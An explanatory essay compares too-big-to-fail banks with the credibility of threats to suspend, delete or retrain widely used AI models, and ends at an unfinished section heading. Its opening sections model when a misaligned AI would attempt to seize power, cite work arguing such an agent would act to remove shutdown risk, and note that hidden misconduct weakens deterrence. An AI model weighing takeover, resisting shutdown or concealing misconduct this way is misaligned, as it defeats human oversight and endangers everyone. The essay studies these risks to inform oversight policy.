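# Too-big-to-fail banks and the threat to shut down valuable AI models

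## The threat to stop a valuable AI model and the banking parallel

People call a bank "too big to fail" when they expect the government to rescue it because its collapse would damage the wider economy. If a regulator threatens to close such a bank for reckless lending, few people believe it, because they know how much damage the closure would do. Threats against artificial intelligence (AI) models may have the same problem. A developer or a government can announce that it will switch off, erase or retrain any model that misbehaves. But if hospitals, software firms and millions of individuals have come to rely on the model, carrying out the threat will hurt them too, and people will have good reason to doubt that it will happen.

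### Why a threat might restrain an AI system

The doubt matters because sanctions could help deter an AI system from trying to seize power. A sanction here is a penalty that humans impose on a model or its developer because the model misbehaved. Researchers call a system misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Such a system could have a reason to seize money, computers and freedom from human correction, because these help with almost any goal. But the attempt can fail. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that disempowering humanity has expected downsides as well as expected benefits, and that we should not expect an AI to try if the downsides are larger. Sanctions are one way to increase the expected downsides. The paper still takes the takeover argument seriously, because for many open-ended goals a great deal of power is more useful than a moderate amount.

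Whether an AI tries to seize power can depend on whether it expects the sanction. Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that good behaviour is worth 100 to an AI, measured by its own goals, and that a successful seizure of power is worth 110. The AI's goals are modest, so total control would add only a little to what it can get anyway. Suppose also that an attempt succeeds half the time, that humans discover every failed attempt, and that the sanction leaves the AI with nothing. If the sanction always follows a failed attempt, an attempt is worth half of 110, or 55, which is far less than good behaviour. If the sanction never follows, a failed attempt leaves the AI where it started, so an attempt is worth half of 110 plus half of 100, or 105, which is more than good behaviour.

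More generally, write *s* for the chance that the attempt succeeds, *W* for the value of success, *B* for the value of good behaviour and *L* for what the sanction leaves. Write *q* for the follow-through probability, the chance that humans carry out the threat once they have found misconduct. Good behaviour is the better choice when

(1 − *s*) × *q* × (*B* − *L*) > *s* × (*W* − *B*).

In the example, *q*, the probability that humans follow through, only has to exceed 0.1, so the threat can work even if they probably won't carry it out. If the AI's chance of success rises to 90%, *q* has to exceed 0.9. If the chance stays at 50% but success is worth 1,000, even a threat that is certain to be carried out fails. Credibility therefore matters most for systems with limited ambitions and a fair but uncertain chance of success. If humans catch only half of the failed attempts, *q* has to be twice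 as high.

The term *B* − *L*, what the AI stands to lose, can also be close to zero. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal for paying AI systems to cooperate, starts from this case. Its example is an AI that wants to make paperclips. If it openly starts making them, humans will soon modify it or shut it down, so it gives up very little by rebelling. The paper proposes paying the AI wages, so that it has something to lose, and training it to prefer a likely small gain to an unlikely huge one. An AI with a strong preference for likely gains, which puts its chance of successful rebellion at 50% and its chance of receiving the promised wages at 51%, would cooperate for a total of about $394. The proposal concerns promises rather than threats, but it also depends on what the AI believes. If the AI thought payment less likely than successful rebellion, no sum would be enough.

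One serious argument that threats of shutdown do harm is that they give a misaligned AI a reason to strike first. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a misaligned agent that faces some probability of human shutdown and incurs a finite penalty if it confronts the humans. The paper concludes that for almost all reward functions (the rules by which such an agent scores outcomes), the best policy is to remove the risk of shutdown at some point, because shutdown ends all future reward.

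How much this weakens the case for deterrence depends on what triggers the shutdown. The paper treats the probability as a reflection of human mistrust or safety measures. An agent that may lose everything however well it behaves has less to gain from behaving, which lowers *B* in the inequality above, but a sanction that good behaviour reliably avoids does not lower *B*. The general result is also open to dispute. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds that informal and formal arguments that AI systems will resist shutdown need substantial further assumptions and evidence to support fears of catastrophe.

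All of this assumes that the threat can affect the AI's behavior. According to *How to Count AIs* (2026), legal penalties can influence an AI agent as long as they help or hinder its goals and it learns of them, even if its training gave the law no weight. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) is more doubtful, because AI agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, which human penalties usually take away.

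### What a sanction can be, and who could impose it

A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that the developer's computers use to produce answers. *Suspension* stops the computers from running the model, or from running it for certain users, but keeps the file. *Deletion* destroys the file, and with it the model, unless another copy survives. *Retraining* changes the numbers so that the model behaves differently, and users may have an older version to work with in the meantime. For AI agents that break the law, *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) also lists deregistering them, banning them from certain activities and confiscating their assets. Some legal scholars have compared deletion to capital punishment, though *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025), a survey of open questions about the public's wish to punish AI, notes that people may not see deletion as harming the machine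 at all.

The developer can do any of these things because it holds the weights, but it also has the most to lose. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* observes that a shutdown harms specific people, such as shareholders, employees and customers, while the benefit is a reduction in some unknown chance of disaster, spread over everyone on Earth. The essay's evidence is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Senior employees were about to receive multi-million-dollar payouts from a share sale that reportedly valued the company at $86 billion, and his departure would have ended the sale. He was back within days. No model was at stake, so the case bears on shutdown only indirectly, but it shows how quickly people with a lot to lose can organise. The essay adds that an all-or-nothing shutdown button encourages delay, because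 nobody wants to press it too early.

Governments can also restrict AI models. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to the recall of a model deployed to "hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute.

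The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By then, Anthropic had agreed to address the security risks, according to a Financial Times account cited in Moon's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Bove called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

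So a government will sometimes stop a popular model with immediate effect. The episode is weaker evidence about sanctions for misconduct, because the order was prompted by a way for users to misuse the model. Stopping the two models also caused fairly little disruption, because Anthropic's other models stayed available and customers had had little time to build their work around the new ones.

The US government has other ways to put pressure on AI companies. President Trump had already told federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, after a dispute about autonomous weapons and surveillance (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). The administration has since drawn up a framework for AI models. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) described the framework, then unpublished, as a de facto licensing system.

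A bill now before Congress is closer to a sanction for misconduct. Announced on 23 July in Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), it would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the Department of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order if, for example, a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitoring, or caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage through unintended conduct. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might begin by limiting access or disabling a single capability. The developer would have to preserve the weights even after a full shutdown, so the harshest order in the bill is still a suspension.

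None of these powers removes a difficulty that *Governing AI Agents* identifies. When people use AI agents for high-stakes work, terminating the agents may cause losses so large that doing so is impractical. Bank regulators have faced the same difficulty for decades.

### How some banks became too big to fail

Most bank closures cause little trouble. *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang, 2026) counts about nine thousand American bank failures in the four years before Congress created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) in 1933, and more than 3,500 since. Only five years since then have had no failures. The FDIC insures deposits up to a limit and takes over banks that fail, typically on a Friday evening, so that customers find the bank open on Monday morning. This is the usual form of *resolution*, a legal process in which a public authority closes or restructures a failing bank while its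 essential services continue. The threat to close a small bank is credible because the owners lose their investment while most customers hardly notice.

Continental Illinois was the biggest bank in Chicago, with roughly $40 billion in assets. It had bought about $1 billion of oil and gas loans from a small Oklahoma bank that collapsed in 1982. In May 1984, rumours that Continental was insolvent set off a run by its large foreign depositors. Most of its funding was above the insurance limit, then $100,000, and some 2,300 smaller banks kept money there. It was what would later be called *systemically important*, meaning so large, connected or hard to replace that its sudden failure would damage the wider economy. The FDIC promised to protect all depositors and general creditors, whatever the size of their claims, and together with a group of commercial banks put in $2 billion of capital. Later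 that year it took an 80% stake. The shareholders lost almost everything and the senior managers lost their jobs, but the creditors got all their money back.

At a congressional hearing that September, the official who supervised national banks indicated that the government would not let the eleven largest fail. Congressman Stewart McKinney replied that the country had a new kind of bank, one too big to fail. The press had used the phrase before, but McKinney made it famous.

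A rescue like Continental's is a *bailout*, public support that keeps a failing firm, and usually its creditors, from bearing the losses. Protecting the creditors matters most, even when the owners lose everything, because lenders who expect a bailout charge a big bank less interest and watch it less closely. The bank can then take bigger risks. Economists call this *moral hazard*, which means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss.

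In 2008 the expectation of rescue proved right, with one exception. Bear Stearns, an investment bank, ran out of cash in March. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lent about $29 billion against Bear's mortgage assets so that another bank, JPMorgan Chase, would buy the firm. In September a larger investment bank, Lehman Brothers, failed to find a buyer. The government did not rescue it, and on 15 September Lehman filed for bankruptcy with $639 billion in assets, the largest bankruptcy in American history. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to American International Group (AIG), an insurer that had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage securities. Public commitments to AIG eventually reached about $182 billion. In October Congress authorised a $700 billion rescue programme. The Treasury set aside $250 billion of it to buy shares in banks, beginning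 with $125 billion for nine of the largest.

Lehman's bankruptcy made the next threat to let a giant firm fail less believable, even though the government had just let one fail. A money market fund (a fund that investors treat much like a bank account) held $785 million of Lehman's debt and could no longer repay its investors in full. Investors pulled out of similar funds, and companies that relied on those funds for short-term loans struggled to borrow. Before September, officials could only guess at the damage a disorderly failure on that scale would do. Afterwards they knew, and the creditors of every comparable firm could see that no government would willingly let it happen again.

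Lehman's bankruptcy also didn't show much about how willing officials were to let a large bank fail. The officials involved said afterwards that they had lacked the legal power to lend to Lehman because it had too little good collateral, though some economists dispute this. If the officials were right, the government never really chose to let Lehman fail.

The underlying difficulty is a *commitment problem*, in which a threat is worth making in advance but not worth carrying out later. Congress tried to make the threat to banks believable again with the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, which required large banks to plan for their own failure and gave the FDIC wider powers to take them over. The Lehman episode suggests that if the first shutdown of a deeply embedded AI model did visible harm, the threat of a second shutdown would be less believable, however firmly the government had acted the first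 time. Nobody has yet tested this.

### Who plays which part

Most published comparisons of AI with too-big-to-fail banks are about money, particularly whether a government would rescue an AI company that could not pay its debts. Comparing the closure of a bank to sanctions on a model is an inference from the two cases, and it is valid only if they are reasonably similar in the relevant ways.

| Part | Bank | AI model |
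|---|---|---|
| Makes the threat | Regulators, such as the FDIC and the Federal Reserve | The government or the developer |
| Carries it out | The FDIC, by taking over the bank | The developer, which controls the weights |
| Owns the business and takes the profit | Shareholders | The developer and its shareholders |
| Lends the money | Bondholders and large depositors | The developer's lenders |
| Depends on the service | Depositors, borrowers and firms that make payments through the bank | Users, and businesses that build products on the model |
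| Behaves in the way that brings on the threat | Managers | The model, within limits that the developer sets |

The developer appears in most rows of the right-hand column. When a bank fails, an outside authority takes charge. According to Anadolu, the Kill Switch bill would not give Homeland Security direct access to a developer's servers, so the company that earns money from the model would also be the one shutting it down.

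The model has no exact counterpart in the banking case. It resembles the bank in that customers would miss it if it stopped, but it is more like the managers in that its conduct brings on the sanction. A manager can lose a salary and often shares, and a bank is a legal person with its own property. A model has no salary or property to lose, and its developer can run thousands of copies at once.

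## Why regulators rescue banks they promised to let fail

### How a good promise becomes a bad choice

Suppose a government wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain. It could announce that it will never build dams or levees there. If everyone believed this, nobody would build, and no houses would flood. But families can predict that once enough houses are standing, the government will build levees because protecting the houses will be better than letting them flood, so they build there despite the announcement.

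The standard economic account of the commitment problem comes from Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). The government in their account means well, understands the economy and picks the best available action each time. It still gets a worse result than a government that could bind itself in advance, because people base their decisions today on what they expect the government to do later.

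A simplified version of their mathematics, with a bank in place of the houses, shows where the loss comes from. Let *x* be the amount of risk that a bank takes and *h* the harshness with which the regulator treats the bank if it fails. Society's welfare, *S*, depends on both. The bank lends first and looks ahead, so *x* depends on the *h* that it expects. A regulator who could fix *h* before the bank lends would choose the level at which

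∂*S*/∂*h* + (∂*S*/∂*x*) × (d*x*/d*h*) = 0.

A regulator who decides after the failure can no longer change the lending. The second term, the effect of harshness on risk-taking, therefore vanishes, and the best choice is the level of harshness at which ∂*S*/∂*h* = 0. But that effect was the only reason to make the threat. Kydland and Prescott point out that even a regulator who weighs every future consequence correctly can go wrong in this way, because the risky loans have already been made.

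They also mention patents, an awkward promise that governments do keep. Once an invention exists, the public would gain most if anyone could copy it, so a government that decided each case afresh would refuse every patent. Few people would seriously consider that policy, and patent law protects inventors for a fixed number of years. The promise holds partly because a patent's owner will go to court if anyone breaks it. No one defends a threat to close a bank in this way, because the bank's owners, lenders and customers all want the rescue, and the taxpayers who pay for it each lose too little to fight it.

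Chari and Kehoe (2013) apply the idea to company failures in *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation*. In their model, managers need the prospect of a costly bankruptcy to do their jobs properly. A government that could commit to a policy would therefore leave private contracts alone and let the bankruptcies happen, but a government that can't commit intervenes.

### A worked example

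Suppose closing a large failed bank would cost the economy 100 through frozen payments, lost credit and damage to other firms. Rescuing it would cost 30 now and encourage banks to take more risk, causing future damage with a present value of 20. The rescue costs 50 in all, so a regulator who cares only about the public good will choose it. The bank's managers and lenders could have predicted this by doing the same sum before the bank made its bad loans.

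The threat was still worth making. Suppose a bank that expects a rescue fails once every 25 years on average. At 30 per rescue, that costs 1.2 a year. A bank that expects closure lends carefully and fails once in 500 years, which at 100 per closure costs 0.2 a year. A believable threat therefore saves 1 a year, which is worth 20 today if it continues for ever and the discount rate is 5%. Before a failure, the regulator only has to announce the policy to get this benefit. Once the bank has failed, protecting the same benefit means closing the bank, which immediately costs 70 more than rescuing it.

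Now suppose officials find a way to close the bank while its essential services carry on, which lowers the cost of closing it from 100 to 40. Closing then costs less than the 50 for a rescue, so the threat becomes believable even though the regulator's resolve hasn't changed. Lowering the cost only to 60 would reduce the damage if the regulator did close the bank, but the regulator would still choose a rescue.

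In theory, raising the cost of a rescue would also work. If a law made rescues so difficult that they cost more than 100, the regulator would prefer to close a failing bank. But whenever a bank failed anyway, the economy would lose the full 100, and in a crisis legislators would face great pressure to repeal the law.

### Why regulators wait

A regulator can also do nothing for a while. Mailath and Mester (1994) analysed this choice in *A Positive Analysis of Bank Closure*, and the University of Copenhagen's lecture slides *Economics of Banking* (2023) summarise their model. In the model, a bank invests its deposits twice, each time choosing between a safe loan and a risky one that pays more if it succeeds but less on average. The regulator sees the first choice and can close the bank at once or leave it open. If the bank fails, the regulator has to repay the depositors and cover the cost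 of winding it up.

Suppose a bank takes deposits of 100 and makes a risky loan that earns 40 with a probability of 70% and otherwise loses everything. If the bank stays open, it will make another such loan. If the regulator closes it after the first loan, the regulator pays the winding-up cost for certain, plus an expected loss of 30 on the loan. If the regulator leaves it open, the expected losses rise to 43.2, but there is only a 51% chance that at least one loan fails and the regulator has to pay the winding-up cost. With a winding-up cost of 20, closing costs 50 and waiting costs 53.4, so the regulator closes the bank. With a winding-up cost of 35, closing costs 65 and waiting about 61, so the bank stays open even though everyone can see that it is making risky loans. Waiting becomes the cheaper choice when the winding-up cost exceeds about 27.

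In the model, a regulator may tolerate a reckless bank because the recklessness might turn out well. University of Copenhagen's *Closing the bank I* (2024), a handout for the same course, notes that the regulator closes the bank in only a few of the possible cases. Regulators may also fail to impose milder penalties. According to *Towards Time-Consistency in Bank Regulation*, a sanction is costly for the regulator as well as the bank, so in a crisis the regulator may be unwilling to enforce its own rules.

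Congress tried to reduce this discretion in 1991 with a law that called for "prompt corrective action" against weakening banks. But *Role of Relative Performance in Bank Closure Decisions* points out that the law also told regulators to deal with troubled banks in the least costly way and left them considerable freedom in deciding how. A rescue may well be the least costly option in a crisis.

### When a threat deters

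Whether the threat changes anyone's behaviour is a separate calculation. Someone who is considering misconduct, and who cares only about average results, will hold back if

detection probability × follow-through probability × loss > gain from misconduct.

Suppose an offender would gain 10 from misconduct, has a 0.5 chance of being detected, and would lose 100 if sanctioned. The threat of the sanction deters the misconduct only if the probability that regulators follow through exceeds 0.2. The inequality in the previous section for an AI's attempt to seize power has the same form.

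The probability that regulators follow through on a threat to close a bank depends largely on the costs of closure and rescue. If everybody knew both costs exactly, it would be either 0 or 1. In practice, managers have to guess. Suppose they know that a rescue would cost 50 but think that closure could cost anything between 0 and 200, with every value equally likely. Then they put the chance of closure at 25%, which is just enough to deter them. If they think closure could cost as much as 400, the chance falls to 12.5% and the threat fails. If a reform convinces them that closure can't cost more than 80, the chance rises to about 63%. A threat against a large bank can therefore work without being certain, but the greater the temptation, the more likely closure has to be.

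Each of the devices that later sections describe works mainly by changing one of these quantities.

| Quantity | Change that helps | Device |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of closing | Lower | Living wills, in which banks plan their own failure in advance, and orderly resolution, which keeps services running during a closure |
| Cost of a rescue | Higher | Legal limits on the use of public money |
| Detection probability | Higher | Inspection and monitoring |
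| Loss to those who backed the risk | Higher | Bail-in, which makes a failing bank's lenders pay for its rescue |
| Gain from misconduct | Lower | Rules that make owners put more of their own money at stake |

### The same numbers for an AI model

Nobody has measured these quantities for an AI model, so this comparison is an inference from banking. Suppose a widely used model has misbehaved and stopping it would cost its users and the wider economy 100. Leaving it running, with a hasty fix and extra monitoring, would cost 30 now and another 20 in later misconduct by developers and models that have learned to expect leniency. The government leaves the model running. It would stop the model if customers could move to another system quickly enough to bring the cost of stopping down to 40.

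The developer, which holds the weights, may calculate differently. It loses revenue if the model stops and pays for the fix if the model keeps running, but most of the later harm falls on other people. If it ignores that harm, counted as 20, its break-even point is 30 instead of 50. If a fallback system then cut the loss from stopping to 40, a government would have reason to stop the model but the developer would not, even if the developer's own loss from stopping were also 40.

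In banking, too, the outcome can depend on who decides. In a model by Rafael Repullo, a central bank and a deposit insurer close banks at different points because each counts only its own share of the costs. Which of them comes closer to the best decision for society depends on how much money depositors have withdrawn.

Regulators may also find it easier to be lenient with AI than with banks. A bank that has run out of cash needs someone to provide more, which in 2008 required a vote in Congress. A misbehaving AI model keeps running unless someone acts. An official who waits doesn't have to ask the public for money and, as in Mailath and Mester's model of bank closure, has a fair chance that nothing terrible will happen.

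The deterrence condition applies to both the developer and the model. Suppose a developer would gain 10 by cutting its safety testing short and would lose 100 if the government withdrew the model. With a detection probability of 0.5, the government again needs a follow-through probability above 0.2. For a model that can weigh consequences, the gain and loss depend on its own goals, and detection may be the weak point. If a capable system could hide its misconduct nine times out of ten, its average loss would be only 10, no more than its gain, even if a sanction always followed detection, so better ways of stopping models would not help.

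### Too many to fail

A regulator that would close one failed bank may rescue several that fail together. In a Bank of England paper, Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007) call this the "too many to fail" problem. A healthy bank can buy a single failed rival and run its business well, but when many banks fail at once, the survivors have too little money to buy them all. The remaining buyers come from outside banking and would make worse use of the loans and branches, so the regulator prefers to rescue some of the banks.

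In the worked example, closing the bank might cost 40 if a rival could take it over and 100 if no rival were left. If a rescue costs 50, the regulator closes a bank that fails alone but rescues banks that fail together. Banks can therefore make a rescue more likely by taking the same risks, for instance by lending to the same industry. This leads to more crises in which all the banks fail at once.

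A regulator might try to remove the incentive by rescuing the banks but taking most of the shares from their owners. Acharya and Yorulmazer argue that this works only up to a point. Owners who keep too small a share of the profits have little reason to choose good loans over loans that benefit them privately, and the rescued bank may be worth less than if the regulator had broken it up.

Small banks have the strongest incentive to copy other banks. A small bank usually can't buy a large one that fails, and it is more likely to be rescued if both fail. A large bank gains from being different, because it can buy a small rival cheaply if the rival fails. As evidence, Acharya and Yorulmazer cite research on American lending to poorer countries before the debt crisis of 1982–84, which found that regional banks had followed the decisions of 24 large ones.

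Farhi and Tirole (2012) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*. Their banks borrow for short periods and lend for long ones, so they need fresh loans when markets dry up. The central bank can help by cutting interest rates, but a cut affects the whole economy, and much of its cost is the same however many banks need help. Suppose the cut costs 200 and each bank's failure costs 100. The central bank will let one bank fail, but it will cut rates to save three. As Farhi and Tirole put it, "It is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles." In their model, breaking up the big banks would not help, because ten small banks with the same exposure need the same cut.

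This argument probably carries over to AI. If one model has a dangerous flaw, a government can stop it more easily when users can switch to a competitor's. But if the leading models share the flaw, perhaps because their developers used similar data and training methods, stopping them all would leave users without a substitute. A developer whose model resembles the others may therefore have less to fear from a shutdown order.

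Leniency towards a group of banks can be justified, however. If a regulator can't tell bad luck from bad management, it may do better to compare each bank with its peers. *Role of Relative Performance in Bank Closure Decisions* examines a rule under which the regulator spares more banks in bad times, when many are in trouble for reasons they didn't control. Managers still have a reason to do better than their peers under this rule.

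### When a reputation helps

Someone who faces the same kind of decision repeatedly has a reason to be tough now in order to be believed later. The worked example already includes this reason as the 20 that a rescue costs in future risk-taking, but that figure covers only one bank. If the regulator oversees four such banks, and one rescue would make all four careless, the future cost is 80. A rescue then costs 110 and closing the bank costs 100, so the regulator closes it. With three banks, a rescue costs 90, so the regulator rescues the bank.

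Reputation therefore helps most when many similar cases will arise one at a time. It helps less when officials look only a few years ahead. Someone who expects to leave in five years, and counts only those years, would put the future cost for all four banks at 20 at most, and would choose a rescue. The banks must also draw the intended lesson. In Farhi and Tirole's account, cheap loans in one crisis show that the central bank will tolerate risky borrowing, and it loses credibility in the next crisis. They describe a related model by Chari and Kehoe in which a single bailout leads everyone to adopt the worst pattern of behaviour, so the fear of losing its reputation can deter a government from bailing banks out.

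The regulators of very large banks are badly placed on most of these points, because such banks seldom fail, and when they do, they often fail together. The FDIC has closed thousands of banks, but investors learn little from the closure of a small-town bank about what would happen to a giant one. Zhang thinks regulators are very unlikely to try an untested tool in the middle of a panic, so he proposes that Congress extend the special procedures for the largest firms to those just below them. Regulators could then practise on failures where mistakes would do less damage. He also warns that procedures for handling one firm at a time don't reassure anyone when the whole system is in trouble.

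An AI regulator could build a record in a similar way, though this is again an inference. It might suspend a single capability for a few days whenever a model broke a rule. Developers would learn that it enforces small penalties, but they would have much less reason to believe it would order a full shutdown, which would cost far more.

### Did expected rescues change what banks did?

The theory predicts that banks take more risk when they expect a rescue. This is hard to test, because governments usually offer guarantees in a crisis, when banks are changing their behaviour anyway. Germany provided a better test, because its savings banks were not in crisis when the decision was made to remove their public guarantees. These are small local banks that belong to their communities. Commercial banks complained that the guarantees were unfair, and after a legal dispute the European Union decided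 in July 2001 to have them removed. They ended in stages by 2005.

*The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2010) studies the change using the accounts of 87,702 business customers of 452 savings banks from 1996 to 2006. It measures each borrower's financial health with a Z-score, which combines ratios such as profits to assets and is higher for safer firms. After the decision, the average borrower's score was 7.5% higher and the average loan was 17.2% smaller. Interest rates rose by 0.46 percentage points relative to safe government bonds, even though the borrowers were safer. The savings banks had dropped some of their riskiest customers and become stricter with new ones.

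Germany went into recession in 2002, which might have made all banks more cautious. Gropp and colleagues checked for this in two ways. Borrowers' average score rose by 0.29 at savings banks that had lent to riskier customers before 2001, and so had probably gained more from the guarantee, but by only 0.08 at the other savings banks. The researchers also compared the savings banks with 877 other German banks that had never had the guarantee. They lacked data on those banks' customers, so they measured how far each bank was from insolvency. By this measure, the savings banks became safer and the other banks became riskier.

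The savings banks' lenders seem to have reacted too. The banks came to rely more on insured deposits and their owners' capital, and less on debt whose price depends on risk. In the weeks around the announcement, the average spread of savings-bank bonds over safe government debt rose from 45 to 51 basis points, while the spread for other banks' bonds fell from 108 to 106. The rise is hard to interpret because these bonds were already trading before the announcement, and the old guarantee still covered debts from before the decision. The guarantee may therefore have been worth more than 6 basis points, or the rise may reflect something else.

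Guarantees can also make a bank more careful. A guaranteed bank borrows cheaply, which makes it more valuable, so its owners have more to lose if it fails. Removing the guarantee removes this reason for caution. According to *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline*, this happened in Germany. The study also finds that the savings banks' borrowing costs rose, but it traces the increase to the Landesbanken, the larger regional banks to which the savings banks were tied, and concludes that the savings banks responded by taking more risk. A summary from ZEW, a German research institute, reports that the Landesbanken had worse credit ratings and higher funding costs once the state withdrew its support.

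The two studies agree about borrowing costs but disagree about lending. Gropp and colleagues took account of how far each region's Landesbank had been downgraded, and found that savings banks in the regions with the worst downgrades had safer borrowers, which is the opposite of what the rival explanation suggests. This finding and the detailed customer data make their account more convincing, but the question isn't settled.

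Even if they are right, the German case supports only part of the argument about too-big-to-fail banks. It suggests that banks behave differently when they stop expecting support, but it doesn't show that a government can end that expectation for a giant bank by changing the law. The average savings bank had assets of about €1.8 billion. Gropp and colleagues regard this small size as an advantage of their study, because a very large bank might have remained too big to fail after losing its formal guarantee.

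### How much was the expectation worth?

For the largest banks, economists have mostly tried to measure how much the expectation of a rescue lowers borrowing costs, a saving that amounts to a subsidy no government voted for. One method compares the two grades that credit-rating agencies give many banks, one based on the bank's own finances and one that includes likely government help. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) used this method to estimate that state support lowered large banks' borrowing costs by about 60 basis points at the end of 2007 and about 80 at the end of 2009. In 2013 the editors of Bloomberg applied the higher figure to the debts of the ten largest American banks and calculated a subsidy of $83 billion a year. The IMF later estimated the subsidy around 2012 at up to $70 billion in the United States and up to $300 billion in the euro area.

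The banks disputed such numbers. Goldman Sachs, which would have benefited from any subsidy, compared bond yields and found that the largest American banks had an advantage of only about 6 basis points between 1999 and the middle of 2007. At that rate, the subsidy on $10 trillion of debt, roughly the amount Bloomberg's calculation implies, would be $6 billion a year.

Estimates of the subsidy differ partly in what they subtract. Investors can sell a large bank's bonds more easily than a small bank's, and a large bank spreads its lending over more regions and industries. Both would lower its borrowing costs even if nobody expected a rescue, so a simple comparison of large and small banks overstates the subsidy. Multiplying the difference in borrowing costs by all of a bank's debts also overstates it, because those debts include insured deposits, for which the bank already pays a premium. Estimates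 based on credit ratings measure what the rating agencies believe, and investors may not agree.

The subsidy also varies over time, because expected support is worth little to a lender who thinks the bank is safe and a great deal when failure looks close. The Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, ran 42 statistical models that allowed for differences in risk between banks. For 2008 and 2009, all 42 found that larger banks borrowed more cheaply than smaller ones. Most of the evidence is compatible with a subsidy of a few basis points in the calm years and a much larger one in the crisis. Bond prices in good times are therefore a poor guide to whether investors believe a government's threat to let a bank fail.

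## What makes a bank or an AI model costly to stop

Whether a government would really close a large bank depends mostly on how much harm the closure would do. Since 2011 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), a body of central banks, finance ministries and supervisors from the largest economies, has published a list of the banks whose failure would do the most harm worldwide. The scoring method is public and fairly simple, and much of it can be adapted to AI models, although it was designed for banks.

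### How regulators score a bank

The method comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Global systemically important banks*, a chapter of the international rules for banks. It measures how much harm a bank's failure would do, not how likely the failure is, so a large, cautious bank can score higher than a reckless medium-sized one. It uses thirteen indicators in five equally weighted categories. The last column of the table is an inference, since the rules cover only banks.

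| Category | What supervisors count for a bank | Possible counterpart for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, roughly everything the bank has lent, invested or promised | The amount of work that people do with the model |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms, and securities the bank has issued | Products and other AI systems that rely on the model |
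| Substitutability | Securities the bank looks after for investors, payments, underwriting, trading volume | How quickly users could move to another model, and what they would lose by moving |
| Complexity | Derivatives, assets without a market price, securities held for trading or sale | Tasks that would stop halfway, and copies that the developer doesn't control |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts outside the home country | Use outside the developer's home country |

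For each indicator, supervisors add up the figures for a sample of at least 75 of the world's largest banks and work out one bank's share:

indicator score = 10,000 × (the bank's amount ÷ the total for the sample).

A bank with 3% of all the exposures in the sample scores 300 for size. Supervisors average the indicators within each category, then average the five categories. Underwriting and trading volume each get half the weight of the other two indicators in their category. A bank that scores 130 or more goes on the list. Supervisors can also use their judgement to add a bank, but under the rules this should be rare.

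An older edition of the standard from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision includes an example of an imaginary bank. The bank has €2 trillion of the sample's €80 trillion in exposures, so it scores 250 for size. It scores 208 for interconnectedness, 392 for complexity and 62.5 for cross-border activity. It also holds a fifth of all the securities that investors leave with banks, which raises its substitutability score to 837. The committee had found that substitutability was affecting the results more than intended, so it caps that category at 500. The cap lowers the bank's final score from 350 to 283.

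The score determines how much extra capital the bank must hold, according to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Systemically important bank buffers*. The names below come from the list of 25 November 2026, as reported in Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026).

| Bucket | Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Banks |
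|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, ICBC |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Seven, including Barclays, Goldman Sachs and UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | Sixteen, including Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo |

The extra capital must be common equity, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before lenders lose anything. Risk-weighted assets are the bank's loans and investments, with the riskier ones counting for more. If the imaginary bank had €1 trillion of them, it would need another €15 billion of equity, or €20 billion without the cap. In the United States, the Federal Reserve sets the buffers itself (Gandel, 2026, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*).

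The empty fifth bucket is meant to discourage the biggest banks from growing. If a bank entered it, the committee would add a sixth bucket with a surcharge of 4.5%.

The surcharge makes a bank less likely to fail, but it doesn't reduce the cost of a failure. For that, authorities rely on other requirements for listed banks, which include planning for resolution and issuing debt that can absorb losses, according to the Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). The scoring rules require supervisors to disregard how good a country's resolution procedures are, so the score measures how much depends on the bank without counting preparations for its failure.

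Each indicator is a bank's share of a total, so the scores also can't show whether the world depends more on big banks than it used to. If every bank in the sample doubled in size, each would keep the same score.

### Scoring an AI model

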